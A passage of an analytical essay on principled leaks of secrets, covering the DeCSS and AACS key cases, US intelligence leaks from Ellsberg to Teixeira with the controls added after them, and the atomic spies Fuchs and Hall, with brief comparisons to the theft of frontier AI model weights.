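In January 2000 eight studios sued in New York. Their main target was Eric Corley, who published the magazine *2600: The Hacker Quarterly* and had posted DeCSS in November with an article about it. On 20 January Judge Kaplan ordered him to remove the program. Corley obeyed, but kept links to other people's copies and urged readers around the world to put up mirrors, which he called "electronic civil disobedience". By July his list had grown to nearly five hundred links. Kaplan thought this probably did not break the letter of his order, but called it "a studied effort to defeat the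 purpose" of the order.

### Code is speech, but it also does things

The studios relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which forbids offering the public a technology designed mainly to bypass access controls on copyrighted works. They did not have to prove piracy, and they conceded that they had no direct evidence of anyone decrypting a film with DeCSS and sending it over the internet. Corley's lawyers argued before the trial that CSS was too weak to "effectively control" access, as the statute requires. Kaplan replied that this reading would limit the law's protection to access controls that nobody could break.

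The harder issue was free speech. Kaplan accepted that both source code and compiled code express ideas. (The judges who ruled for Bernstein had not decided whether compiled code does.) But a program also makes a computer do something, and Congress had banned programs like DeCSS because of what they do. Kaplan compared the ban to a law against burglars' tools. He therefore applied the same fairly lenient test under which Karn had lost, and upheld the ban.

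Kaplan concluded that the law had to stop the distribution of DeCSS, since nobody could practically control its use afterwards. He was answering the objection that the program harms nobody until someone uses it to pirate a film, and that the law should go after that person. He compared two kinds of epidemic. Closing a poisoned well ends the outbreak it caused, but finding the first patient achieves little when people infect one another. A pirate with a printing press is like the well, because the copyright owner can trace the books back to the press and shut it down. DeCSS is like the contagious disease, because everyone who downloads it can pass on a perfect copy. Kaplan also said the comparison fails in one respect, because sick people usually go to a doctor, while people who have DeCSS are not suffering and have no reason to come forward.

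The comparison describes the spread of DeCSS well, but it also casts doubt on Kaplan's remedy. If finding the source accomplishes nothing, an order against one magazine can hardly accomplish much. Corley's lawyers said the order would be like locking the barn door after the horse had gone, and Kaplan admitted that this troubled him. But he replied that if the existence of other copies were a defence, every defendant would encourage others to make some, and that a court will stop a man from setting fire to a pasture even if a wildfire is already approaching it. These are good reasons for holding Corley responsible, but an order against him would not remove the program from anyone else's site.

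Kaplan also banned Corley from linking to DeCSS, mainly because some of the linked sites were abroad and American courts might have no power over them. To protect ordinary linking, he required clear and convincing evidence that the person linking knew the program was on the linked site, knew that offering it was unlawful, and made the link to spread it.

In the appeal brief for *2600*, the digital rights group EFF (2001) pointed out that CSS checks whether a player is licensed, not whether the viewer has bought the disc. It also argued that code cannot be separated into expression and function, because a programmer cannot change one without changing the other. The Second Circuit upheld Kaplan's ruling on 28 November 2001. It agreed that programs can be speech, and that a recipe is still speech even though it calls for an oven. But a recipe produces nothing unless a cook reads it, understands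 it and decides to follow it, whereas DeCSS works for anyone who can click a mouse. The judges acknowledged that they had to allow either some loss of communication or some decryption, and deferred to Congress's choice.

### Can a published secret still be a secret?

The DVD CCA fared worse in California, because it relied on trade secret law. One defendant, Andrew Bunner, was a part-time Linux user who read about DeCSS on Slashdot and posted it. According to the Supreme Court of California's *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), he said he wanted to make Linux more attractive and to let other programmers improve the code. In January 2000 a trial judge ordered him and the other defendants to stop publishing DeCSS. The judge reasoned that if posting a secret online destroyed its legal protection, thieves would post their secrets "as quickly as possible and as widely as possible".

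An appeal court held that the order violated free speech. The state's supreme court disagreed in August 2003, but only on the assumption that CSS was still a trade secret, and it sent the case back for the appeal court to check whether it was. Stanford CIS (2003) notes that the supreme court called its decision "quite limited". The DVD CCA dropped its suit against Bunner in January 2004 (Los Angeles Times, 2004), but the appeal court ruled anyway because the issue was likely to come up again.

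On 27 February 2004 the California Court of Appeal ruled for Andrew Bunner, who had posted the DVD decryption program DeCSS online. By early November 1999 news sites were reporting that DeCSS was free to download. If Bunner posted it after that, he disclosed no secret, and the DVD Copy Control Association, which had sued him, had no evidence of when he posted it. Even if he posted it earlier, an order made the following January could not protect a secret that everyone interested already had. The court left open that a secret could survive a posting so obscure or brief that it never reached anyone who could use it. The owner of a leaked secret can still sue the original thief, but the thief may be anonymous or unable to pay.

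The California Court of Appeal also explained that the usual defendant in a trade secret case is a competitor, who has as much reason as the owner to keep a stolen secret from everyone else. The people who posted DeCSS "also wanted the whole world to have it". Trade secret law therefore offers an owner little help against an ideological leaker once the file has spread. It is still uncertain how much help it offers, because the court said only that CSS "may have lost" its trade secret status, and the association had given up before a trial could settle the matter.

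The New York and California judges both quoted the same earlier opinion, in which a judge worried that any internet user could destroy valuable property by posting it. They still reached opposite results, because the DMCA bans a decryption tool whether or not its workings are secret. A studio could therefore win an injunction against a program that was already widely available online.

### Two acquittals in Norway

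Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen under a law against breaking into other people's data. They asked for a 90-day suspended sentence and the seizure of his computer. The Oslo court acquitted him on 7 January 2003, and the appeal court unanimously acquitted him again on 22 December. Prosecutors confirmed on 5 January 2004 that they would not appeal again, according to EDRi's *Norway* (2004).

The appeal judges reasoned that Johansen had bought his DVDs and was entitled to watch them. Norwegian copyright law let people make copies for private use, and the small print on a DVD case could not take that right away. The law also allowed reverse engineering to make one program work with another. The prosecutors argued that "the nomad" had admitted to having no legal copy of Xing's player, but the judges found this unproven, and Johansen had not heard of it until a month after he published DeCSS.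 The judges also found that he was not an accomplice to any piracy by others, because the program had a lawful use.

The judges in the two countries also disagreed about how dangerous DeCSS was. The Norwegian judges noted that sending an uncompressed film over a fast home connection in 1999 took about 12 days, so they did not think DeCSS seriously threatened the studios. Kaplan had seen evidence that free software could shrink a decrypted film to fit on a CD, and that the studios' expert had swapped one film for another online in about six hours. Kaplan better understood where the technology was going. But Skjæggestad and colleagues seem right that CSS failed more because it was weak than because anyone attacked it especially hard.

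### Haiku and a prime number

Some protesters tried to show that no court could ban the program without banning things that were obviously speech. David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, assembled an online gallery of CSS descramblers in many forms, including plain English. In 2001 the programmer Seth Schoen rewrote the method as a poem of several hundred haiku, precise enough for a reader to turn back into working code.

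The same year, Phil Carmody hid the program in a prime number. Any computer file is a string of digits, so it can be read as one very large number. Carmody took a compressed copy of the source code and added digits to the end, which the decompression software ignores, until the number was prime. One of his primes had 1,905 digits, large enough to be included in a published list of record primes, so people had a mathematical reason to print it regardless of what else it contained. Carmody's supporters argued that if DeCSS was illegal, then a number was illegal too.

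Touretzky had made the same argument at the trial before Kaplan, where he testified for Corley. He convinced Kaplan that code and an exact description of it convey the same ideas, but he conceded that this could mean the ban was too narrow rather than too broad. The studios had not asked for a wider ban, so Kaplan never had to decide whether a poem could break the law. The Second Circuit reasoned that a government may ban skeleton keys even if some of them have slogans written on them, and this reasoning would probably cover the prime number as well. The protesters were right that code is expression, and the judges agreed, but the judges could still restrict the program.

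### The key that users posted on Digg

The film and electronics industries designed AACS, the successor to CSS, on the assumption that keys would leak. AACS protected films on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs with 128-bit keys, and its administrators could stop a leaked key from working on new discs by changing the data on them. In February 2007 a member of a hobbyists' forum posted a key, only 32 characters long, that worked on the discs released by then. In April the administrators began sending legal notices to websites that showed it. On 1 May the news-sharing site Digg started deleting posts that contained the key, and its users filled the front page with it. That evening Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, gave in and posted the key himself. By one widely reported count, the number of pages Google found containing the key rose from under 10,000 to about 300,000 overnight.

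The spread of the AACS key is better evidence than DeCSS that suppression draws attention. Corley's list also grew after the lawsuits, but DVDs were becoming more popular and DeCSS would have spread to some extent anyway. The AACS key had been public for more than two months without many people noticing, and the surge of posts came within hours of the deletions. Still, most of the people who posted the key had probably never tried to decrypt a disc, so the page count measures anger at censorship much better than it measures copying. Posting the key also took little effort, since all of it fits in a headline.

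Unlike the DVD industry, the administrators could stop a leaked key from working on new discs, and they did so from late May. Hobbyists had found the replacement key before those discs reached the shops.

### What the studios kept

As with export controls on encryption, the law worked best on companies that were easy to find and had a business to lose. Kaplan had predicted that his ruling would "serve notice on others", and companies did take notice. In 2004 federal judges stopped 321 Studios from selling a popular DVD-copying program, and the company closed within months. In 2009 another judge blocked RealDVD, a RealNetworks program that saved films to a hard drive. The main Linux distributions leave DVD decryption out of their standard installation, so users have to find and add it themselves. DVD player makers went on signing licences and following their rules.

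But it did not keep decryption out of every mainstream product. VLC, a free media player that began as a student project in France, is one of the most widely used in the world and has long included code that decrypts DVDs without a licence. In 2005, anyone could find a way to copy a DVD with a few minutes' searching. American DVD sales nevertheless kept growing until the middle of that decade. The lawsuits may have kept copying just inconvenient enough for most customers, or most people may have preferred to buy films anyway; the sales figures fit both explanations.

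## What did the intelligence leaks change inside the agencies?

Intelligence agencies, unlike the film studios, can investigate people before trusting them with secrets, watch what they do on secure networks, and refer leakers for prosecution under laws that carry long prison terms. Even so, American insiders have released secrets on a large scale several times since 1971. Daniel Ellsberg, Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden leaked documents, and leaks in 2016 and 2017 exposed NSA and CIA hacking tools. From 2010 on, the agencies added controls after each big leak, but they were often slow to apply them, and large leaks continued.

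### Ellsberg and the newspapers

The Pentagon Papers ran to 7,000 pages, and only fifteen copies existed. Ellsberg, who had helped write them, asked for a full set in 1969 while working at RAND and received one to keep in his office safe. By that autumn he was photocopying it. According to Famous Trials, he thought that once people understood how earlier presidents had misled them about Vietnam, they would stop believing the current one. The Federal Judicial Center's *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts* recounts one of the study's many examples, Lyndon Johnson's decision in April 1965 to send American ground troops on the offensive, which he hid from the public.

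Ellsberg took the Pentagon Papers to members of Congress before he approached the press. According to *The Daniel Ellsberg (Pentagon Papers) Trial*, a chronology of the case, he began giving the study to Senator William Fulbright in November 1969. In January 1971, Senator George McGovern promised to read it aloud in the Senate, then backed out a week later. Ellsberg approached the New York Times in March.

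Ellsberg and the *Times* were both selective. Four volumes on peace negotiations stayed secret, and University of Texas Press notes that Ellsberg accepted that they were especially sensitive. *Times* reporters spent two months going through the rest, according to UMass Amherst's *Wouldn’t you go to prison to help end this war?*. The National Archives' *Pentagon Papers* reports that about a third of the study was new to the public when the government released it in full in 2011.

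Two days after the first article appeared, the government won a temporary court order against the Times, the first time it had tried to stop a newspaper from publishing. Ellsberg responded by giving copies to the Washington Post, and other papers soon had them too, so the government had to seek one injunction after another. On 30 June 1971 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the government had not justified a prior restraint.

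Prosecutors also charged Ellsberg with twelve felonies, which carried up to 115 years in prison, as he recalls in *Pentagon Papers*. He was the first journalistic source to face charges under the Espionage Act of 1917, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. In April 1973 prosecutors disclosed that men working for the Nixon White House had burgled his psychiatrist's office in search of damaging material. The judge dismissed the case two weeks later, before the jury reached a verdict. Most of the jurors said afterwards that they would have acquitted him, according to Time's *Pentagon Papers*.

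Time also reported that the FBI knew by early 1970 that Ellsberg was copying parts of the study, more than a year before it reached print. So this was the first famous leak of the period, and the first in which officials had a warning and did not stop the leaker. The burglars belonged to a White House unit whose job was to stop leaks, and the scandal ended the unit.

### Manning, WikiLeaks and the 2011 order

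Manning was far more junior than Ellsberg but had access to many more secrets. After the attacks of September 2001, agencies had put many of their secrets on shared networks so that analysts could connect them. As a result, Manning, a 22-year-old soldier in Iraq, could open diplomatic cables from American embassies worldwide. In 2010 she sent WikiLeaks about 250,000 cables, along with war logs from Iraq and Afghanistan and a video of an American helicopter crew killing civilians in Baghdad. She told her court-martial in 2013 that she had hoped to start a public debate about American military and foreign policy.

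WikiLeaks first shared the material with the Guardian, the New York Times and Der Spiegel, which chose what to publish and removed the names of people at risk. But an encrypted copy of all the cables was circulating online, and a book by a Guardian journalist printed the password. In September 2011 WikiLeaks published the whole set with the names left in, so the newspapers' editing could no longer protect the people named. The general who had led the Pentagon's review of the leak later testified that he knew of nobody killed because the documents named them.

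A military judge convicted Manning of 20 offences, six of them under the Espionage Act, but acquitted her of aiding the enemy. She received 35 years, and President Obama commuted the sentence after she had spent about seven years in custody.

The main reform after Manning addressed how she had been able to leak, not what her documents revealed. In October 2011 Obama signed an order that followed the proposals of a committee formed after the WikiLeaks releases, according to the White House. The order, *Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011), required every agency with a classified network to appoint a senior official to protect it, run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, and assess its own compliance every year. It gave a task force under the attorney general and the director of national intelligence one year to write binding minimum standards. The order covered contractors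 as well as employees.

The order also barred agencies from using these programmes to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. Those laws cover people who go to an inspector general or to Congress, but not someone who gives secrets to a newspaper, whatever the secrets reveal. Under the new programmes, agencies would therefore treat a leaker like Ellsberg as a threat.

### Snowden and the phone records

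Snowden began copying documents in bulk in July 2012, nine months after Obama signed the order. As a contractor in Hawaii who maintained NSA computer systems, he had much wider access than most analysts. He removed more than 1.5 million documents, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016).

Snowden revealed his identity in a Guardian interview (Greenwald, MacAskill and Poitras, 2013). He said that he wanted to inform people of what their government did in their name, and that he could have become rich by selling the documents. He contrasted himself with Manning, saying that he had evaluated every document he disclosed and had chosen journalists he trusted to decide what should stay secret. The journalists did withhold a great deal. His claim to have evaluated every document is harder to accept, because British officials counted about 58,000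 British intelligence documents alone in material they seized from one reporter's partner.

The House committee was far more hostile, concluding that most of what Snowden removed had nothing to do with privacy and that he was a disgruntled employee. Managers had reprimanded him two weeks before the mass copying began. He later said his breaking point was misleading testimony by the director of national intelligence in March 2013, but by then he had been copying files for eight months.

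The dates undermine the story about a breaking point, but they don't show that Snowden invented the principle. He told Greenwald and colleagues that he had first thought of exposing secrets years earlier, while working for the CIA in Geneva. The committee's work also warrants caution. Its staff didn't interview Snowden or his colleagues, to avoid disturbing a future trial, and relied instead on officials who had read reports of interviews with the colleagues. The summary says Snowden never earned a high school equivalency diploma, but a footnote cites an associate who claimed to have seen official records of it. The Intercept (2016) reported that Snowden and other critics rejected the findings.

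The committee also argued that Snowden was not a whistleblower, because he never took his concerns to officials who could investigate them. He could have gone to the committee itself, but its leaders already knew about the phone-records programme that caused the greatest outcry and had let it continue. The Federation of American Scientists argued that congressional oversight had failed in the years before the leak because the committees had not represented the range of public concern about surveillance.

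Under that programme, the NSA collected bulk records of Americans' calls, which showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The law allowed the government to demand records relevant to an authorised investigation. Government lawyers argued that every record was relevant, because analysts could find the suspicious calls only by searching all of them. A federal appeals court in New York rejected this argument in May 2015, and in June Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which largely ended bulk collection.

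Another appeals court agreed in September 2020, in the case of four Somali immigrants whom a jury had convicted of sending money to a terrorist group. Hanna (2020), in *Metadata Collection Violated FISA, Ninth Circuit Rules*, explains that the defendants learned of the collection only because of Snowden. After the leak, officials had defended the programme by saying it helped to catch one of them. The judges held that the programme broke the surveillance law and was probably unconstitutional. But after reading the classified files, they found that the trial evidence did not depend on it, contrary to the impression officials had given, and upheld the convictions.

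Snowden's leak led more directly to a change in the law than any other intelligence leak, but the change was limited. Congress kept the separate power that lets the NSA obtain foreigners' messages from American internet companies, and renewed it in 2018 and 2024. Prosecutors charged Snowden in June 2013 with theft and two Espionage Act offences, but he has lived in Russia since that month and has never stood trial.

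### How much did the NSA fix?

The NSA began work on 40 security measures in June 2013, the month the stories appeared. One was two-person access control, which bars anyone from entering a data centre or machine room alone. The rule is meant to ensure that a leaker would need a second person to help, or at least to ignore the leak. In August 2013 the agency's director, Keith Alexander, said it would also cut the number of system administrators by about 90 per cent.

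By June 2015 the NSA was telling Congress that it had finished 34 of the 40 measures. The Department of Defense Inspector General then audited seven that concerned people with privileged access, meaning more control over a system than ordinary work requires. In August 2016 the auditors reported that the NSA had carried out two of the seven effectively and two in part, including the two-person rule. It had failed on the other three: it had not fully installed the technology to monitor privileged users, effectively reduced their number, or reduced the number of people authorized to move data on and off its systems. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) notes that the agency had at least sorted administrators into tiers and taken privileges from some of them.

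The inspector general blamed the lack of a strategy. The NSA had drawn up a long list of measures under pressure, without a detailed plan for carrying them out or for judging when each was complete. The NSA agreed with all the recommendations, though the auditors thought some of its responses were incomplete. Some of the trouble was probably unavoidable, because a big agency needs many administrators to keep its computers running.

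### The CIA's hacking tools

In April 2016, Joshua Schulte stole hacking tools from the CIA, where he had written such tools since 2012. By then, the agency had had five years to learn from Manning's case and almost three to learn from Snowden's. WikiLeaks began publishing the stolen material on 7 March 2017 under the name Vault 7.

The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) found that everyday security had become "woefully lax". Users shared administrator passwords, and most of the agency's sensitive cyberweapons were open to people who did not need them. The network where developers built the tools did not record what users did, so investigators could only estimate that Schulte, whom they did not name, had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes.

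This network had nevertheless met all the agency's requirements. The CIA had concentrated on protecting its main office network and largely left the teams that ran specialised systems to oversee their own security. The developers had prioritised building new weapons over protecting existing ones, and had not planned how to limit the damage if a tool became public.

The CIA learned of the theft almost a year after it happened, when WikiLeaks announced it. The task force warned that if the thief had given the files to a foreign government instead, the agency might still not know. Agencies are more likely to discover a theft when the files are published, so known cases probably make leaking look more common, relative to spying, than it is.

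The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder of finished tools, partly because the CIA had protected it better and partly because, at several terabytes, it was harder to remove. The second reason gives some support to RAND's argument that the size of frontier models makes them harder to steal.

The investigators' findings became public because prosecutors used a redacted version as evidence at Schulte's trial. Senator Ron Wyden then obtained that version from the Justice Department, as his office explained in *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

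### Was Schulte acting on principle?

The evidence points mostly to a grudge as the motive for the Vault 7 leak, although WikiLeaks said in 2017 that its source wanted a public debate about the control of cyberweapons. According to *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, managers moved Schulte to another branch in March 2016 after disputes with a fellow developer. In April they warned him for restoring his own access to a project he had left, and that month he took the files. Prosecutors called the theft revenge, and the judge, Jesse Furman, also attributed it to anger and spite.

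In 2018, while in jail awaiting trial, Schulte wrote in a journal about his plans for an "information war" that would close embassies and end American occupations abroad. But he wrote this two years after the theft, and it may show only how he had come to see himself. He denied being WikiLeaks' source, so he has never given his reasons for the leak. Snowden also had quarrels at work, but he explained his aims under his own name within days of the first stories.

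In 2020 a jury convicted Schulte of contempt and lying to the FBI but could not agree on the main charges. A second jury convicted him of the theft and the leak in July 2022, and a third convicted him in 2023 of possessing images of child sexual abuse. In February 2024 Furman sentenced him to 40 years, most of it for the leak, according to Fortune (2024). It was the longest sentence yet for disclosing defence secrets in a case other than traditional spying for another state, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (*A record sentence in the ‘Vault 7’ leak case*).

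Prosecutors put the CIA's losses from the Vault 7 leak at hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of that damage came from exposure, because foreign targets who knew about the tools could recognise and block them. By October 2017 WikiLeaks had published mainly manuals and only limited source code, so most readers had documents about the tools rather than working copies, and no widespread attacks followed.

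### EternalBlue, from leak to epidemic

A person or group calling itself the Shadow Brokers started publishing NSA hacking tools in August 2016, two weeks before the inspector general reported that the agency's repairs were unfinished. They tried to auction more of the tools for bitcoin, with little success. In April 2017 they complained at length about President Trump's policies and released the password to one archive. Six days later they posted working tools for breaking into Windows computers.

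The Shadow Brokers' identity and motive remain unknown, so nobody can say whether theirs was an ideological leak, or even whether an insider was involved. They asked for money and made political speeches, and either could have been a pretense. Some former officials suspected Russian intelligence. Investigators also looked at Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had hoarded secret files at home for two decades. He was sentenced to nine years in prison in 2019, but prosecutors never accused him of passing anything to the Shadow Brokers.

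The most damaging tool was EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows network file sharing and worked without the victim clicking on anything. A program carrying it could therefore spread from one computer to the next by itself. The NSA had reportedly used the flaw for more than five years before it realised the tool was no longer secret and warned Microsoft. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tool.

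Microsoft had released a patch for Windows two months before WannaCry struck on 12 May, but many organisations had not installed it. WannaCry locked the files on a computer and demanded a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries, nearly all of them running a version of Windows that the patch covered. English hospitals and surgeries cancelled about 19,000 appointments, and the British government later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide cost ran to about $4 billion. Within hours, a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, found a way to stop the program spreading, which limited the damage. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

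NotPetya followed on 27 June. It looked like ransomware but destroyed data permanently. Its makers planted it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million, FedEx about $400 million and the drug company Merck more than either. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. The United States and its allies blamed Russian military intelligence.

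Some of this damage would have happened even without the leak of EternalBlue, because NotPetya could also spread with stolen passwords, which let it reach patched computers. NSA tools could also escape without a leak. The security firm Symantec found that a Chinese-linked group had used versions of some of them at least a year before the Shadow Brokers released theirs, perhaps after capturing them from an NSA attack. But it is hard to see how WannaCry would have spread as it did without EternalBlue. Within a month of EternalBlue's release, WannaCry's makers had a powerful weapon that they had probably been unable to build themselves.

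The patch was available before attackers had the tool, but the tool was still used in one of the costliest cyberattacks in history. Misuse of leaked model weights would not depend on a single flaw that a software company could fix.

### Vetting and the Espionage Act

Besides monitoring their networks, agencies changed how they check people with security clearances. They used to reinvestigate people with top-secret clearances only every five or six years. In 2018 the government began to replace this system with continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check records of arrests, debts and foreign travel. By late 2021 the Defense Department had enrolled everyone it had cleared.

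Continuous vetting should catch an employee in financial trouble sooner but, like any screening for debts, may miss someone who leaks on principle. According to the House committee, the investigation for Snowden's first top-secret clearance found one person who advised against giving him access, and he passed a polygraph.

Prosecution became more common too. Before 2009 the government had charged only a handful of people under the Espionage Act for giving secrets to the press. The Obama administration charged about eight, and later administrations brought more cases. The act makes no exception for disclosures in the public interest, and judges have generally not let defendants tell juries why they leaked. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, was sentenced in 2018 to more than five years in prison for sending a news site a single report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. In 2024 Julian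 Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty to conspiring with Manning to obtain and disclose secrets. This was the government's first Espionage Act conviction for publishing secrets.

These prison sentences may well deter people who leak casually or out of spite, but are less likely to deter someone who has already accepted the punishment. Snowden told Greenwald and colleagues that he expected the government to accuse him of breaking the Espionage Act, and he went ahead anyway.

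### Did leaks fall?

There is no reliable count of leaks. Agencies sent the Justice Department 120 reports of suspected leaks in 2017 and 88 in 2018, but the figures depend on how readily officials report them, and most leaks to journalists are small. A better test of the controls is whether they stopped a leaker they should have stopped easily.

Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, supported computer systems at an intelligence unit on Cape Cod. For about a year he shared classified material, much of it on the war in Ukraine, with friends in a chat group on Discord. He seems to have wanted to impress them, so his leak was not ideological. But he had the same kind of technical access as Snowden, and he used it ten years later, when agencies had supposedly learned to watch people with that access.

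His colleagues did notice, but members of the unit failed to take proper action after at least four security incidents, the Air Force inspector general found, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*. WBUR (2023) reported that some officials intentionally did not do what the rules required. A timely report could have ended the leak months earlier.

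The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels. It removed the wing's commander and took the intelligence group off its mission, which other units were still carrying out eight months later, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). Punishing supervisors as well as the leaker gives supervisors a reason to report warning signs. Teixeira pleaded guilty to six Espionage Act offences and was sentenced to 15 years in prison in November 2024.

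The agencies have probably become better at finding leakers than at stopping them. The FBI arrested Teixeira a week after the press reported the leak. In October 2024 a CIA analyst, Asif Rahman, leaked documents on Israel's plans to strike Iran, and agents arrested him within a month. A quick arrest limits how much more a leaker can release, but it doesn't remove the documents already online.

Insider-threat programmes also have to employ people, who have beliefs of their own. In May 2025 the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, who worked in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider-threat division, on a charge of trying to pass secrets to a friendly foreign government. According to prosecutors, he had written that he did not share the Trump administration's values.

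## Who has given away weapons secrets on principle?

Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall were physicists at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. During the Second World War, they each gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Neither knew about the other, and neither did it for money. In 1979 Howard Morland, an American peace activist, worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from published sources and wrote a magazine article about it because he thought nuclear secrecy was harmful. These cases are harder to judge than those involving encryption or DVDs, because the technology can kill millions of people and those who released it seem to have been sincere.

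Physicists started atomic secrecy themselves. *Secrets* (Bernstein) recounts that the discoverers of plutonium wrote up their work for a journal but held back the details until after the war. The army later added mail censorship and phone taps at Los Alamos, but *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that this security caught no spies there. It did lead to Hall losing his clearance in 1946, but for reasons unrelated to his spying. He had been receiving left-wing publications, and his sister-in-law had jokingly written to ask him for a bomb for Guy Fawkes Day.

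### What Fuchs and Hall passed on

Fuchs risked his life as a communist student in Germany while the Nazis were coming to power, and then fled to Britain. He volunteered to help the Soviets in 1942, according to a summary of his security file from Britain's National Archives, and kept passing them information until 1949. In his statement to investigators, which the archive publishes as *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said he had at first meant only to tell the Soviets that work on the bomb was under way. They asked for details, so he gave them mainly his own results, and then, at Los Alamos, the principle of the plutonium bomb, which he called "the worst I have done". After the war he grew uneasy and began to hold things back.

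That principle was implosion, in which explosives surrounding a ball of plutonium squeeze it until it can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Implosion mattered because plutonium was much easier to make than bomb-grade uranium.

Hall came to Los Alamos from Harvard in January 1944, aged 18. That October, on leave in New York for his birthday, he and his friend Saville Sax went looking for a Soviet agent. Hall found one and gave him a report on the laboratory and its scientists. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*, later that year he handed Sax a sheet of paper describing implosion, which Sax carried to New York. Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, who wrote a book about Hall, believe that he told the Soviets about implosion before Fuchs did. Having two independent accounts also made each more credible in Moscow.

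### Hall's case against an American monopoly

Hall gave no public explanation until 1997, two years after the US government released decrypted Soviet messages that named him. In a statement for Albright and Kunstel's book, he wrote that in 1944 he had worried about an American monopoly of atomic weapons "if there should be a postwar depression". In a television interview a year later, he said a monopoly might have turned one nation into a menace like Nazi Germany. His argument, including a step he left unstated, runs roughly as follows.

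1. After the war, the United States would be the only country with atomic bombs.
2. A country with such a monopoly might attack or bully others, especially if an economic collapse brought extremists to power.
3. If a second country had the bomb, each would deter the other.
4. American leaders would not share the bomb willingly. (This is the unstated step.)
5. So a scientist who was able to end the monopoly ought to do it.

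Someone could make much the same argument about a frontier AI model that only one company has.

Hall was probably right that American leaders would not share the bomb. The FBI watched the physicist Niels Bohr for urging President Roosevelt to tell the Soviets about the project, according to Dave Lindorff in The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*.

It is much less clear whether the monopoly was dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists argued in 1994 that the West had shown little inclination to exploit it through risky expansion, let alone a preventive war. Lindorff replies that in the late 1940s the Pentagon had serious plans for a first strike, using the hundreds of bombs it expected to have by 1951, and that the Soviet Union got its own bomb before the Pentagon could carry them out. Military staffs plan for many wars that no president intends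 to fight, so these plans are weak evidence that the United States would have attacked. But four years of American restraint are also weak evidence of how the United States would have behaved after twenty years of monopoly.

Hall feared that the United States might become a dictatorship, but he gave the secret to a country that already was one. Haynes and Klehr argue in *Venona* that Stalin became bolder once he knew that espionage would soon give him the bomb. They also speculate that the spies may have caused the Korean War, a claim that Walter and Miriam Schneir treat as an exaggeration in The Nation's *Cables Coming in From the Cold*. Hall could answer that deterrence requires only that two powers fear each other, even if the second isn't virtuous. That is true, but both must stay cautious for as long as the weapons exist. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, as Hall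 would have hoped, though luck may have had a lot to do with that during the Cuban missile crisis. He also expected the standoff to lead to a ban on nuclear weapons, but it led to an arms race.

Even if someone ought to have ended the monopoly, that didn't entitle Hall to do it. Other scientists shared his worry, but Bohr lobbied and the physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned. Hall, at 19, talked it over with his old roommate and then made an irreversible decision on behalf of everyone else. Nobody could overrule him or hold him to account, though American voters had no say in building the bomb either, since they did not know about it. The Federation of American Scientists called people like him "arrogators". Wellerstein suspects that Hall's talk of a balance of power was partly a later rationalisation, and that ego mattered too.

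Hall and Fuchs both went further than they had planned. Hall wrote that he "anticipated a very limited contact", and Fuchs had meant only to reveal that the project existed. By 1950 Fuchs had changed his mind about the people he was betraying, but he could not take back the secrets he had already handed over. He told his interrogator that he had come to see a "deep rooted firmness" in many of the English people he met at work.

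### How much time did the spies save?

The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, closely resembled the one the Americans had dropped on Nagasaki. Estimates of how much longer it would have taken without spies range from six months to five years. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate that Fuchs alone saved the Soviets six months to two years. Georgy Flerov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet bomb, said the spies saved one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). Albright and Kunstel estimate that Fuchs and Hall together saved two to five years, and Haynes and Klehr say the spies saved several years and made the bomb much cheaper to develop.

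These figures differ partly because they cover different spies and partly because the witnesses wanted credit. In the 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers said their information had made the bomb possible. The scientists who had built it were furious and published the secret record to show what they had done themselves. They conceded that the intelligence had helped them avoid unproductive approaches, but said they still had many problems to solve.

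Wellerstein gives a deeper reason why the time saved is hard to estimate. The Soviets did not entirely trust the stolen information, so they redid all the work independently. Because they skipped no stage, historians have to guess how long the Soviets would otherwise have spent on mistakes the information helped them avoid.

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviets also depend on how quickly they could produce plutonium. A stolen design saves no time if the country would have finished its own before it had enough plutonium for a bomb. The spies passed on some information about producing plutonium, but according to Wellerstein the Soviets had to work most of that out themselves. This makes the shorter estimates more plausible. If espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by only a year, Hall probably did less good than his admirers believe and less harm than his critics believe.

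### Why Fuchs went to prison and Hall did not

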